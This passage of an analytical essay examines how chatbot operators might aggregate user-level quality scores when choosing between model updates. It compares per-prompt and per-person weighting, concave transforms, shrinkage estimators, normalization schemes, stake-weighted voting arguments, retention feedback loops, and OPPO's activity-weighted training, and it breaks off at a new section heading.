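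At ε = 2 the split has the opposite effect. The transform is then −1/u, so the single prompt contributes −1/64, or about −0.016, and the four prompts contribute 4 × (−1/16) = −0.25. For any ε other than 1, dividing a task's utility equally among k prompts multiplies its contribution by k^ε:

k × g(u/k) = k^ε × g(u).

This makes a positive contribution larger and pushes a negative one further below zero.

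The formula assumes that the four scores add up to the value of the task, but quality ratings may not. A rater who thinks each of the four answers was good for its step might give each one 64. The table shows what this one user would add to each sum.

| Rule | One prompt at 64 | Four prompts at 16 | Four prompts at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw per-prompt sum | 64 | 64 | 256 |
| Concave per-prompt sum, ε = 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
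| Concave per-prompt sum, ε = 2 | −0.016 | −0.25 | −0.063 |
| Equal-person sum | 64 | 16 | 64 |
| Transformed-average sum, ε = 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Transformed-total sum, ε = 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

No rule gives the same value in all three columns. The scores must measure benefit if a rule uses a person's total, and quality if it uses a person's average. The concave per-prompt sum changes with the split for either kind of score.

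Splitting can also change which update wins. At ε = 2, Update B wins when the heavy user sends 90 prompts, and the two updates tie at about 143. If the heavy user splits every request in two and each half gets the rating the whole request would have had, the count rises to 180 and Update A wins.

It is often unclear where one task ends. *How People Use ChatGPT* gives the invented example of a user who asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers and then writes "10 more". The second message means nothing by itself, so the study's software classified each message together with up to ten earlier ones. The user could have asked for 13 activities at the start and sent one prompt instead of two.

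Poor answers can also produce extra prompts. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a method for training models on real users' feedback, describes such feedback as full of dissatisfaction and repeated edits. Suppose one assistant gives an answer worth 64 at the first attempt, while another gives two answers worth 16 each before reaching 64. If we add up the square roots of these values, the first assistant scores 8 and the second scores 16. The second also has the higher raw sum, 96 against 64, but the first has the higher average for the user, 64 against 32.

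### Negative terms when ε is above 1

When ε is above 1, every prompt contributes a negative number to the sum, because the Atkinson formula divides u^(1−ε) by 1 − ε. This number gets closer to zero as the answer improves but never reaches it. At ε = 2, even a perfect answer contributes −0.01. Each added prompt therefore lowers the sum, however good the answer is, and a system that nobody uses has the highest possible sum, zero.

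This does no harm when the set of prompts is fixed, because only differences matter, but it does when people can leave. If a light user whose only prompt scores 16 stops using the system, the sum at ε = 2 rises by 1/16 = 0.0625. Raising that prompt's score from 16 to a perfect 100 would add only 0.0525. The sum therefore rises more when the system drives the user away than when it serves them perfectly.

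At ε = 1, whether adding a prompt raises or lowers the sum depends on the unit of utility. On a scale from 0 to 100, adding a prompt with utility above 1 raises the sum, because the logarithm of its utility is positive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the logarithm of every utility below a perfect score is negative, so adding the same prompt lowers the sum unless its score is perfect.

An operator can fix the sign by choosing a threshold c and summing g(u) − g(c) over prompts. Each prompt then raises the sum if it is served above c and lowers it if served below. With c = 25 and ε = 2, a prompt at 64 adds about 0.024 and a prompt at 16 subtracts about 0.023. Philosophers who study populations of different sizes call such a threshold a critical level. The choice of c doesn't affect rankings when the number of prompts is fixed, so an operator can't infer c from how they rank updates like A and B. The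 threshold also solves only part of the problem, since the sum still rises when a user served at 16 leaves.

### Agents that make many calls

An agent is an AI system that carries out an instruction in a series of steps, often calling a language model at each one. If the log records every call as a prompt, one instruction from one person can add many terms to the welfare sum.

Suppose someone gives an agent a task worth 64, and the agent makes 50 calls that contribute equally. With the square root, the task adds 8 × √50, or about 56.6, to the total, more than the 40 from all ten light users in the original example. At ε = 2, the task adds about −39.1, compared with about −2.0 for all eleven original users together. In both cases, the total depends heavily on how the software divides its work.

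If a developer does the same task in 25 calls, the square-root contribution falls from 56.6 to 40, although the user loses nothing and probably gets the result sooner. At ε = 2, the same improvement raises the contribution from −39.1 to −9.8, but this change doesn't measure how much the user benefits either.

Simple programs can cause the same problem. Some of the templated prompts that Hicke and Tomlinson found in WildChat are requests for translation, and someone translating a thousand sentences this way may think of it as one job.

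The operator can avoid most of this by scoring each instruction once, according to the final result. But if someone tells an agent to handle their email for a month, that one instruction may cover hundreds of tasks. Counting instructions would then understate how much the person uses the system.

### Total and average views

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most well-being overall, and on the average view, it is the one with the most well-being per person. Both views rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is the same, just as a sum and an average over prompts give the same ranking when the number of prompts is the same.

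The best-known objection to the total view is Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. In the raw per-prompt sum, 5,761 nearly useless answers with a utility of 1 have a higher total than the heavy user's 90 prompts at 64. If we take the square root of each utility, 721 are enough. A concave transform with ε below 1 makes the problem worse because it gives low scores relatively more weight.

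A different problem with averages is that they rise when people with low scores leave. If all ten light users left the eleven-person system, the per-person mean would rise from 20.4 to 64. Update B also raises it to 64, but by serving those ten people well.

The equal-person sum averages utility over each person's prompts, then adds these averages across people. An extra mediocre prompt can therefore lower a person's contribution, while an extra user with a positive average always raises the sum. The transformed-total sum uses totals at both levels, so every extra prompt with positive utility raises it if ε is below 1.

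The comparison with population ethics is limited, because nobody fails to exist when a prompt goes unsent. The person who would have sent it may have found the answer elsewhere or decided they didn't need it. We can judge whether they lost anything by comparing what the prompt would have given them with what they did instead. The same comparison applies to a user who leaves. An operator could keep former users in the calculation and score them by how well their alternative serves them, but this information would be hard to get.

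The choice of zero also matters more when numbers vary. In population ethics, zero normally marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, but for service scores it may be only a convention. Subtracting 20 from every score doesn't change how the raw sum ranks Updates A and B. But it puts each light user at −4, so the raw sum would rise whenever one left.

### When better service brings more use

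Suppose the developers ship Update A and the heavy user responds by sending 108 prompts instead of 90. The heavy user's share of all prompts, and so of the weight in the raw per-prompt sum, rises from 90% to 108/118, or 91.5%. If half of the light users also leave because the service didn't improve for them, the share rises to 108/113, or 95.6%.

The raw sum favors the heavy user even more in the next decision. Suppose the developers can again give either 17 points to each of the heavy user's prompts or 48 points to each of the remaining light users' prompts. The first option adds 108 × 17 = 1,836 points to the sum, and the second adds 5 × 48 = 240. The ratio is now 7.65 to 1, up from 3.19 to 1 in the first round.

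Counting each person once would stop the heavy user's extra prompts from adding weight, but it wouldn't correct for the departures. The heavy user would be one of six people instead of one of eleven, so their weight would rise from 9% to 17%.

Some evidence links good service to continued use. Han and colleagues compared Meta AI users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active between days 8 and 14. Users whose share of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up share went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down share with 7% lower odds. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so a 7% fall would turn a 50% chance of staying into about 48%.

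The comparison accounts for how many prompts people sent on their first day, among other things, but it can't show that better answers made people stay. Someone who already likes chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back. Han and colleagues also caution that long-term outcomes such as retention can be much harder to predict from a model's responses than immediate reactions are.

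### A model of shrinking groups

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, gave an early account of this kind of loop. Developers repeatedly retrain a model on data from its current users, always aiming for the lowest average loss, which is a measure of error. People who suffer higher losses are more likely to leave. For each group k, the expected number of users in the next round is

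λₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ,

where λₖ is the expected number now, Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν is the share of users who stay at that loss, and bₖ is the number of new users. Each user supplies one data point per round, so a group loses influence only by losing people. With a chatbot that learns from its log, a group could also lose influence because its members stay but send fewer prompts.

Their simplest example has two equal groups, one best served by the answer −1 and the other by +1. The system gives everyone the same answer, and each person's loss is the squared distance from the answer they need. Retraining produces the average, 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. Suppose the share of users who stay is e^(−loss). If one group grows to 55% of users, the answer moves 0.1 toward the one that group needs. The larger group's loss falls to 0.81 and the smaller group's rises to 1.21, so about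 44% of the larger group stay but only 30% of the smaller one. With just enough new users to hold two equal groups steady, the larger group's share rises to about 55.5% in the next round. The imbalance keeps growing until the system serves one group almost exclusively.

This loop doesn't always occur. Whether a balance between groups is stable depends on how much a gain for one group harms the others and how readily people leave when service gets worse. An improvement that helps everyone may not start the loop. The risk is greater when groups need different things from the same model, or when developers have limited time and keep spending it on the same people.

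Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. The best simple classifier for one group was right only half the time for the other. Random differences were enough to upset the initial balance, and on most runs one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues then tested autocomplete systems with 1,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Each person used one of ten systems to retype ten tweets, either in African-American English or in Standard-American English. The systems differed in training method and in the proportions of the two dialects in their training data. Participants rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. Because a full online experiment would have cost too much, the researchers used these answers to simulate who would stay or leave over several rounds, rather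 than observing it. Participants copied tweets the researchers had chosen, so they didn't necessarily speak the dialect they typed.

The proposed remedy, distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the worst average loss over all populations sufficiently similar to the observed one. In practice, it ignores examples with losses below a threshold and gives more weight to those far above it. Developers don't need to know who belongs to which group, but the guarantee depends on an assumed minimum size for the smallest group. In the autocomplete study, median satisfaction for African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and retention rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard-American English.

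The method has a weakness similar to that of a concave per-prompt sum. It gives weight to high-loss examples, whoever they come from. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that its guarantee is tighter when losses vary much more between groups than within them. In *PRISM-X*, 77% of the variation in ratings was within people, so a similar method applied to chatbot ratings might pick out bad conversations more than badly served people. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that malicious or noisy data can look like a neglected minority.

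### What later work adds

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends the analysis to people who leave because a system treats members of their own group unequally. It gives conditions under which these departures, like those caused by errors, increase the imbalance between groups.

People can often switch to another service instead of giving up. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022), users move towards services that work better for them while each service retrains on its current users. In every stable outcome, each group uses a single service, and people end up better served than they would be with only one service. But *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) constructs cases in which services specialize too much, and learning settles at a point where at least one service has a high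 error.

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) uses mathematics from ecology and concludes that learning may push a population of users into an unfavourable state unless someone intervenes. It assumes that each user belongs to exactly one group, a simplification for people who use a chatbot for many purposes.

The loop can also work through engagement, without anyone leaving. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how a less accurate model of some users' tastes leads to less relevant recommendations, which those users engage with less. This is closer to a falling usage count than users leaving is. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically for agents that look up stored documents before answering. When these agents learn from feedback, they can serve minority groups progressively worse. The derivation assumes an effectively infinite number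 of documents, so the effect could differ in a real system.

An operator may not notice any of this in the log. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of non-native speakers who stop using speech recognition because it misunderstands them. The system then gets data only from native speakers, so the new data doesn't show the failure. Weighting current users equally can't fix this. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding of research in this area is that fairness in each round may not produce fairness over the whole period, and may even harm the disadvantaged group.

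Most of this is theory or simulation. It shows how a loop can arise, but not how strong one is on any particular chatbot.

### Does use grow where service is good?

In a 0.1% sample of users who opened ChatGPT accounts between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages per day after six months. The data end on 31 May, so only accounts opened by the end of November could have reached six months.

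OpenAI left out people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, but it doesn't explain how it treated people who stopped later. This could matter a lot, because if half of a group of equally active users left and the rest each sent 50% more messages, the group as a whole would send 25% fewer.

Chatterji and colleagues found that daily messages per weekly active user had grown in every group of users who signed up in the same period. That measure excludes people who have left. But the total number of messages from the earliest users, which does reflect departures, fell somewhat in 2023, began growing again in late 2024, and was higher than ever by mid-2025. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth in use both to improvements in the models and to people slowly discovering new uses for what the models could already do, but only the first is a response to better service.

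Another of their findings fits the idea that use grows where service is good. Messages asking ChatGPT for information or advice have grown faster than messages asking it to produce something, and they also get higher quality ratings, both from users and from software that estimates satisfaction. But this compares kinds of message, not people, and the faster growth may have other causes.

On Bing Copilot, by contrast, Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual habits barely changed, and moderately active users sent fewer messages per conversation over time. If habits are that stable, an update may only slightly change how many prompts the remaining users send, and departures and new arrivals could matter more. Live tests that randomly assign users to different chatbot versions could measure both effects by recording who leaves and how many prompts the others send.

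## Counting each person once: the rules and whom they favour

Per-person normalization is any rule that stops a person's weight from growing in full proportion to their usage count. The equal-person sum gives everyone the same weight. Milder rules let heavy users keep some extra weight, either by capping the number of prompts that count for each person or by multiplying each person's average by n^α, where n is their number of prompts and α is between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives the equal-person sum, and α = 1 gives the raw per-prompt sum.

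The table shows what Updates A and B add under each rule. The cap counts at most six prompts per person, drawn at random from that person's record. The power weight uses α = 0.5, and g is again the square root.

| Rule | Gain from Update A | Gain from Update B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw per-prompt sum | 1,530 | 480 | A |
| Concave per-prompt sum | 90 | 40 | A |
| Equal-person sum | 17 | 480 | B |
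| Transformed-average sum | 1 | 40 | B |
| Transformed-total sum | 9.5 | 40 | B |
| Raw sum, at most six prompts each | 102 | 480 | B |
| Averages weighted by √n | 161 | 480 | B |

With a cap of K prompts, Update A adds 17 × K, so it wins only if K is above 28. A cap may therefore not change the result. For example, the limit of 200 prompts per user ID that Ouyang and colleagues set for their dataset wouldn't remove any of the heavy user's 90 prompts.

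With a power weight, Update A adds 17 × 90^α, which is more than 480 only when α is above about 0.74. As a person's use grows, a power weight slows the growth of their influence but never stops it, as a cap would. If the heavy user sent 900 prompts, Update A would still add 102 under a cap of six. With α = 0.5, it would win by 510 to 480, because the square root of 900 is 30.

The log doesn't determine which cap or which α an operator should choose. Since either choice can decide the outcome, the operator should make it before finding out which update it favours.

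The transformed-total sum also weights each person by a power of their usage count n. Because √(nū) = √n × √ū, it equals the transformed-average sum with each person's term multiplied by √n. For the Atkinson family, the multiplier is n^(1−ε) whenever ε isn't 1, so the parameter that sets the priority for low totals also sets how much weight usage gets. This rule favours update A only when ε is below about 0.22. At ε = 1, usage has no effect on a choice between updates that leave the counts unchanged. When ε is above 1, a heavy user gets less weight than a light user who receives the same quality.

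### Worse off by average, better off by total

Suppose the heavy user's 90 prompts each had a utility of 4, while a light user's only prompt had a utility of 16. The heavy user is worse off by average utility (4 against 16) but far better off by total utility (360 against 16).

This can change a decision. Suppose an operator can improve every answer by one point, but only for one of these two people. At ε = 0.5, both transformed sums favour the heavy user, the transformed-average sum because their average is lower and the transformed-total sum because 90 answers improve at once. At ε = 2, the two sums favour different people. The transformed-average sum gives the heavy user's gain 16 times the weight of the light user's, while the transformed-total sum gives it less than a fifth of the weight.

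Totals also depend on where zero is, even when the question is only who is worse off. If an answer has to score 5 to be of any use, the heavy user has wasted their time 90 times. Measured from 5, their total is −90 and the light user's is 11. The order of the totals reverses once zero is above about 3.9, while the order of the averages stays the same wherever zero is. An operator who ranks people by total therefore has to know which score means no help at all.

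### The noise in small averages

A light user's average may be a single score. Apart from any rating error, that score is a complete record of how the system served the person this week, but it is a sample of one for estimating how well the system serves them in general.

Let σ² be the variance of one person's scores around their general level, and suppose it is the same for everyone and the scores are independent. The average of n prompts then has a sampling variance of σ²/n. The per-prompt mean of the eleven-person system averages 100 prompts, so its variance is σ²/100. The variance of the per-person mean is

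(σ²/90 + 10σ²) / 11² ≈ 0.083σ²,

which is about 8 times as large. Nearly all of it comes from the ten light users. In general, the ratio between the two variances is the mean usage count multiplied by the mean of 1/n.

If the within-person variance is 476, as in *PRISM-X*, the standard error is 2.2 points for the per-prompt mean and 6.3 for the per-person mean. A test this small could easily miss Update A's 1.5-point gain in the per-person mean, but would be unlikely to miss Update B's 43.6-point gain. With a thousand copies of the system, the standard error of the per-person mean would fall to 0.2 points. The noise matters in small tests and for small groups of users, but hardly at all in a plain average over millions of people.

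Adding users doesn't remove the transformed-average sum's downward bias from noise, because each new light user adds the same bias. With a square-root transform and a variance of 476, a one-prompt user whose general level is 64 counts as if they were about 1.9 points worse off. For someone with 90 prompts, the difference is about 0.02 points.

### Shrinkage and the PEBS method

Statisticians handle unreliable averages with shrinkage. They pull each person's estimate towards a common value, and pull harder when there is less data:

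estimate = ω × own average + (1 − ω) × common value, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance between people's true levels, and V is the sampling variance of this person's average. *PRISM-X* found a variance of 144 between people, so ω is 0.23 for someone with one prompt, 0.60 for someone with five and 0.96 for someone with 90. If the common value is 60, the estimate is about 50 for a user whose only prompt scored 16 and about 18 for a user who averaged 16 over 90 prompts.

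Raj's PEBS method applies this formula to a related problem. It shrinks estimates of how each person uses a rating scale, and doesn't estimate how well a system serves them. A shared reward model first predicts a reward for each response. PEBS then fits a straight line for each person,

rating = slope × predicted reward + offset.

The slope is how much the person's rating rises when the predicted reward rises by one unit, and the offset is their baseline. PEBS then shrinks the slope and the offset separately towards values for the whole population. The reward model does not need retraining.

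Raj tested the method on the same 1,394 PRISM participants, who had each rated between 6 and 144 responses. Raj repeatedly held back some of each person's ratings and predicted them from the rest.

| Method | Typical error, in points out of 100 | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rewards without calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.0% |
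| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting a separate line for each person, and shrinkage adds 0.4 points. The offset matters much more than the slope, since shrinking offsets alone gives a 7.5% improvement. When Raj predicted each person's later ratings from their earlier ones, the full method's improvement was still 7.55%. On PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, it was 9.66%.

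PEBS helps light users least. With about three ratings per person, it predicted worse than one common line for everyone, and it did better only from five ratings onwards. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings to predict as well as the common line. Raj therefore recommends using the common line until someone has given five ratings, which in the eleven-person system would leave ten people without their own line.

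The method also made predictions worse for 28.1% of the people in PRISM. People with few ratings get the most shrinkage, and if they mostly come from underrepresented groups, the method pulls the estimates for those groups towards everyone else's. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when a decision depends on rare but real extremes. PEBS also didn't improve predictions of which of two responses a person would prefer. These were right 68.34% of the time with or without it, because adjusting scores along a rising straight line keeps responses in the same order.

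An operator who shrinks users' average scores towards a common value has to choose that value carefully. PEBS calculates its population slope by weighting each person's slope by 1/V, so that precise estimates count for more. For an average score, V is σ²/n, so the same weighting gives the per-prompt mean. In the eleven-person system, shrinking towards that mean of 59.2 would raise each light user's estimated score from 16 to about 49, hiding most of the evidence that the system serves ten people badly. Shrinking towards the per-person mean of 20.4 would raise it to about 19.

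### One person with several accounts

Rules that count people depend on knowing which accounts belong to the same person. If the heavy user spread the 90 prompts over 29 accounts, the equal-person sum would count them 29 times, and Update A would win by 493 to 480. The transformed-total sum would favour Update A once they had 18 accounts with five prompts each. With a cap of six prompts per account, five accounts would be enough.

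The raw per-prompt sum has an advantage here, because 90 prompts add the same amount however many accounts they come from. A person's total weight is unaffected by how they split their use only if it is proportional to their number of prompts. Any per-person normalization therefore lets some users gain influence by spreading their prompts over several accounts.

Many people with two accounts probably keep their work separate from their private life, and few users would open extra accounts to influence an average they never see. The risk is greater when someone has a clear interest in the result, such as a company that wants the model to suit its own product. The opposite error happens when a family shares one account and counts as one person.

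### Equal counting and equal scaling

Giving each person one term in the sum doesn't guarantee equal influence. Someone who uses the whole scale from 0 to 100 can move the sum much further than someone who never goes outside 45 to 55.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) compare ways of putting different people's utilities on a common scale. Preferences alone don't fix the unit, because a person's utilities would describe the same preferences if they were all multiplied by ten. The paper mostly discusses how to weigh rival moral theories against each other, but its authors regard the two problems as formally analogous.

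Range normalization rescales each person's utilities so that everyone has the same distance between their best and worst options. Variance normalization gives everyone the same variance, which one can do by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation. The two can select different options. Suppose Dana and Eli score five versions of an assistant:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Standard deviation |
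|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49.0 |
| Eli | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 33.1 |

Dana's and Eli's scores both already have a range of 100, so range normalization leaves them unchanged and selects version 4, with 130 points to version 5's 100. Variance normalization selects version 5, by 3.02 to 2.95, because it shrinks Dana's scores more than Eli's.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that range normalization gives too much influence to scales like Dana's, which sort nearly everything into two extreme groups. They tentatively prefer variance normalization because it best captures "equal say". One of their arguments treats a person's scores for five options as the coordinates of a point in five-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no say, and their point lies on the line where all coordinates are equal. The distance from a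 person's point to this line measures how much say they have. Ordinary distance to the line is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so equal distances mean equal variances. A different definition of distance would support range normalization instead.

The other argument for variance normalization concerns voting power. Giving a person slightly more weight should improve the decision, on average, by that person's own standards. Variance normalization is the only method that makes this improvement the same for everyone when the improvement is also measured on the normalized scale.

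People might exaggerate their scores to gain influence. According to *Comparing Utilities*, variance normalization removes this incentive if everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. But *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no efficient normalization can prevent people from gaining by lying unless one person dictates the result.

On a chatbot, equal scaling is hardest for light users, because someone with one prompt has only one score, so there is no spread to divide by. A wide spread may also come from the service rather than the person. If the quality of a user's answers really does alternate between 36 and 100, dividing by the standard deviation treats that user like someone who exaggerates.

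Normalizing within a single decision can also erase how much each person stands to gain. If Updates A and B are the only options, both methods turn the heavy user's 17 points and each light user's 48 points into votes of the same size. Update B then wins by ten votes to one, and would win by the same margin if it gave each light user only one extra point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to normalize across all the decisions one might face, partly so that some decisions can matter more to a person than others. They admit this is much harder in practice.

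### What comparison data can support

The transformed-average sum needs a common unit and a meaningful zero, but rewards learned from comparisons have no meaningful zero. The equal-person sum needs only the common unit, because adding 20 to all of one person's scores raises the sum by the same amount under every update and so doesn't change how the updates rank.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove how the lack of a fixed zero for rewards affects combining different people's rewards. They divide people into types, each with its own reward function. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards changes no observable choice, so a rule that combines the types' rewards should rank responses the same way whatever those constants are.

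They conclude that the rule must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. The change in the combined reward between two responses can depend only on how much each type's reward changes, and not on the levels it starts from. The effects of successive changes then have to add up, and under weak conditions such as continuity, only a linear function does this. (Strictly, an increasing function of a weighted sum would also pass the test, but it ranks responses in the same order.)

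An example with two types shows how the square root fails:

| | Rewards for response 1 | Rewards for response 2 | Sums of square roots | Plain sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 1 and 10 | 4 and 5 | 4.16 and 4.24 | 11 and 9 |
| First type's rewards raised by 20 | 21 and 10 | 24 and 5 | 7.74 and 7.14 | 31 and 29 |

Both rows predict the same choices, but the sum of square roots favours response 2 in one row and response 1 in the other. The plain sum favours response 1 in both.

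The result rules out maximizing the lowest reward and maximizing the product of rewards, as well as the transformed-average and transformed-total sums, but it does not determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues consider the average over users the natural choice and say that unequal weights need strong justification. A sum with weights proportional to usage is also affine, though, so the theorem limits how an operator can give priority to badly served people, but does not address whether frequency should count. An operator could avoid this limit by collecting ratings with a fixed meaning for zero, such as "this answer was no help at all".

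The unit comes from Shirali and colleagues' assumption that the same formula turns reward differences into choice probabilities for every type. If someone chooses carelessly, their choices look more random, and under the formula they count as caring less about the difference.

Shirali and colleagues prove that even with a shared unit, learning the average from anonymous comparisons is impossible in general. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that standard training also gives less influence to people with strong preferences. In a version of their example, 70% of people prefer a response by 1 unit and 30% prefer the alternative by 10. On average, people prefer the alternative by 2.3 units. But the larger group picks the response 73% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so the response wins about 51% of comparisons and standard training gives it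 the higher reward. Taking one comparison from each person wouldn't prevent this.

Aouad and colleagues' method finds the correct order when people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In this lopsided example it would make the same mistake, because it also follows the majority.

### The case for letting use count

A utilitarian who believes the scores measure real welfare has good reason to reject all of these rules. On that view, an operator who ships Update B instead of Update A gives up 1,050 units of benefit. The raw sum already treats people equally in the sense that matters to a utilitarian, because it gives a unit of benefit the same value whoever receives it. The equal-person sum gives a unit of benefit on one of the heavy user's prompts a ninetieth of the weight it gives a unit for a light user.

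A similar dispute exists about votes. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* states that giving each individual's opinion equal weight is widely considered the defining feature of democracy. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that power should instead be proportional to people's stakes, meaning how much the choice between the options affects their interests. They accept equal votes in national elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. When stakes are very unequal, they consider equal power disrespectful to people who must then submit to the will of those with less at stake. They also argue that people have more control over their own lives if they have more power over the decisions that affect them most.

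Brighouse and Fleurbaey support their principle with a theorem as well. Suppose everyone votes for whichever of two options, x and y, is better for their own interests, and person i's vote has the weight

|g(Iᵢ(x)) − g(Iᵢ(y))|,

where Iᵢ measures how well an option serves that person's interests. The weighted majority then always chooses the option with the higher sum of g(Iᵢ). This holds because each person's weight is exactly what they stand to gain or lose in that sum.

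If we measure interests by each person's total utility and apply no transform, the heavy user has 1,530 votes for Update A and each light user has 48 for Update B, so Update A wins. If we take the square root of the totals, the heavy user has about 9.5 votes and each light user has 4, so Update B wins. The theorem turns any measure of interests into voting weights, but doesn't show that the number of prompts belongs in that measure.

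Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that stakes differ from one pair of options to the next, so one has to measure them separately for each pair. The raw per-prompt sum meets this requirement because it multiplies the usage count by the change in quality, so a heavy user has no influence on a choice that doesn't affect them.

### Is use a good measure of stakes?

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also want votes to be proportional to stakes. They divide a person's stake into how many of their interests a decision affects, how important those interests are, and how strongly the decision affects those interests. A usage count is at best a rough guide to the first of these. If the scores measure only the quality of answers, multiplying them by usage gives 90 requests for limericks more weight than one question about chest pain.

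The prompt count also rises when software splits a task into many calls, and falls when people give up on a system that serves them badly. People who can afford a higher limit can send more prompts. This resembles the worry that basing votes on stakes would favour the rich. Angell and Huseby reply that having a lot of money at stake doesn't necessarily mean having a strong interest. By the same reasoning, a person who sends many prompts doesn't necessarily have a strong interest either.

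But this criticism of usage counts fails if the scores measure benefit, because they then already include how much each prompt matters. A translator who saves one minute on each of 90 documents benefits 90 times as much as one who saves a minute on a single document. Even if usage is a poor measure of stakes, it may be better than none, since counting everyone equally treats a person who relies on the system for their job as having no more at stake than someone who tried it once. The faults of usage counts are a better reason to use a weight that rises more slowly than n than to ignore usage.

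Angell and Huseby also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power, which they could divide as they like among the decisions that affect them. A chatbot operator could give each user one unit of weight to spread over their prompts. By default, each of a user's n prompts would get a weight of 1/n, as in the equal-person sum, but users could move weight to the answers that mattered most to them. The weights would then reflect importance without giving more total weight to people who send more prompts. Angell and Huseby reject the proposal for votes because people with more at stake overall would get no more power than anyone else.

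The choice between Updates A and B depends on how much a point of average quality is worth to each person. Update A is better only if a point is worth more than about 28 times as much to the heavy user as to each light user. This is believable if the heavy user works with the system all day and the light users were only curious, but much less believable if the light users needed help and stopped after one prompt because the answer was bad.

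## What happened when systems reweighted their users

Several working systems already do not count every interaction equally. Their developers mostly wanted better training data, faster service or more reliable tests, and rarely had fairness between heavy and light users as their main aim. Their results still give some idea of how much changing the unit being counted matters in practice.

### Activity weights in OPPO's assistant

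When someone opens Xiaobu, the assistant on OPPO's phones, it shows up to three suggested queries before they type anything. *InitGen* describes the small language model that writes these suggestions and how OPPO trains it on clicks. Each training record covers one request for suggestions, and it counts as a success if the user clicked any of the suggestions shown. Very active users produce more records, so the engineers sort users into groups by how often they have used the assistant and multiply each record by

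weight = σ(average click rate − group's click rate) + 0.5.

Click rates are in percentage points. σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with 0 mapped to 0.5. A group whose click rate equals the average therefore gets a weight of 1. If the average is 1.06%, a group at 2.01% gets a weight of about 0.78, and a group at 0.78% gets a weight of about 1.07.

Usage counts determine a person's group but don't appear in the formula. More active groups generally click more often, so the formula tends to lower their weight. A very active group that rarely clicked would gain weight instead.

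The weight also stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so it can change the ratio between two people's records by a factor of at most three. In the eleven-person system, the heavy user would still count at least 30 times as much as a light user, and about 66 times as much with the two weights just calculated. OPPO's full system multiplies the activity weight by a second weight, based on how highly a separate ranking model scored the suggestions, and takes the square root of the product. This weakens the correction further, because the activity weight can then change the ratio by a factor of at most about 1.7.

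Another training step probably has the opposite effect, because it favours the records of people who click a lot. Clicks are rare, and the model began to write incoherent queries when the engineers trained it on the natural mix of successes and failures. They therefore kept every success and discarded enough failures to leave equal numbers of each.

OPPO tested the activity weight for at least a week by randomly assigning users to a model trained with it or one trained without it.

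| Users | Click rate without the weight | Click rate with the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Above-average click rate in the past | 2.01% | 2.03% |
| Below-average click rate in the past | 0.78% | 0.85% |
| All users | 1.06% | 1.12% |

*InitGen* reports an overall rise of 5.7%, which matches the rounded rates, but the raw counts of clicks and suggestions give 5.1%. The paper gives no margins of error. If every click were independent, the rise among people who seldom click would be much too large to be chance, while the rise among the others could easily be chance. The true margins are probably wider than independence would imply, as with the hearts that Han and colleagues counted.

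The outcome measure, click rate, is the number of clicks divided by the number of suggestions shown, so someone who opens the assistant 50 times in a week has about 50 times as much influence on the rate as someone who opens it once. The engineers reduced the weight of active users in training but judged the new model by a measure that still gives those users their full weight.

The people who gained weren't necessarily light users either, because the table groups people by past click rate, not activity. A heavy user who always opens the assistant with a question in mind, and so ignores the suggestions, belongs in the second row.

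The activity weight was also the least effective of four changes that OPPO tested in sequence. Adding the user's city and interests to the model's input raised the click rate by 11.6%, the ranking weight raised it by 19.6%, and daily retraining raised it by 20.1%. The paper's headline result, a rise from 0.95% to 1.61%, is the combined effect of all four.

### Example counts in federated learning

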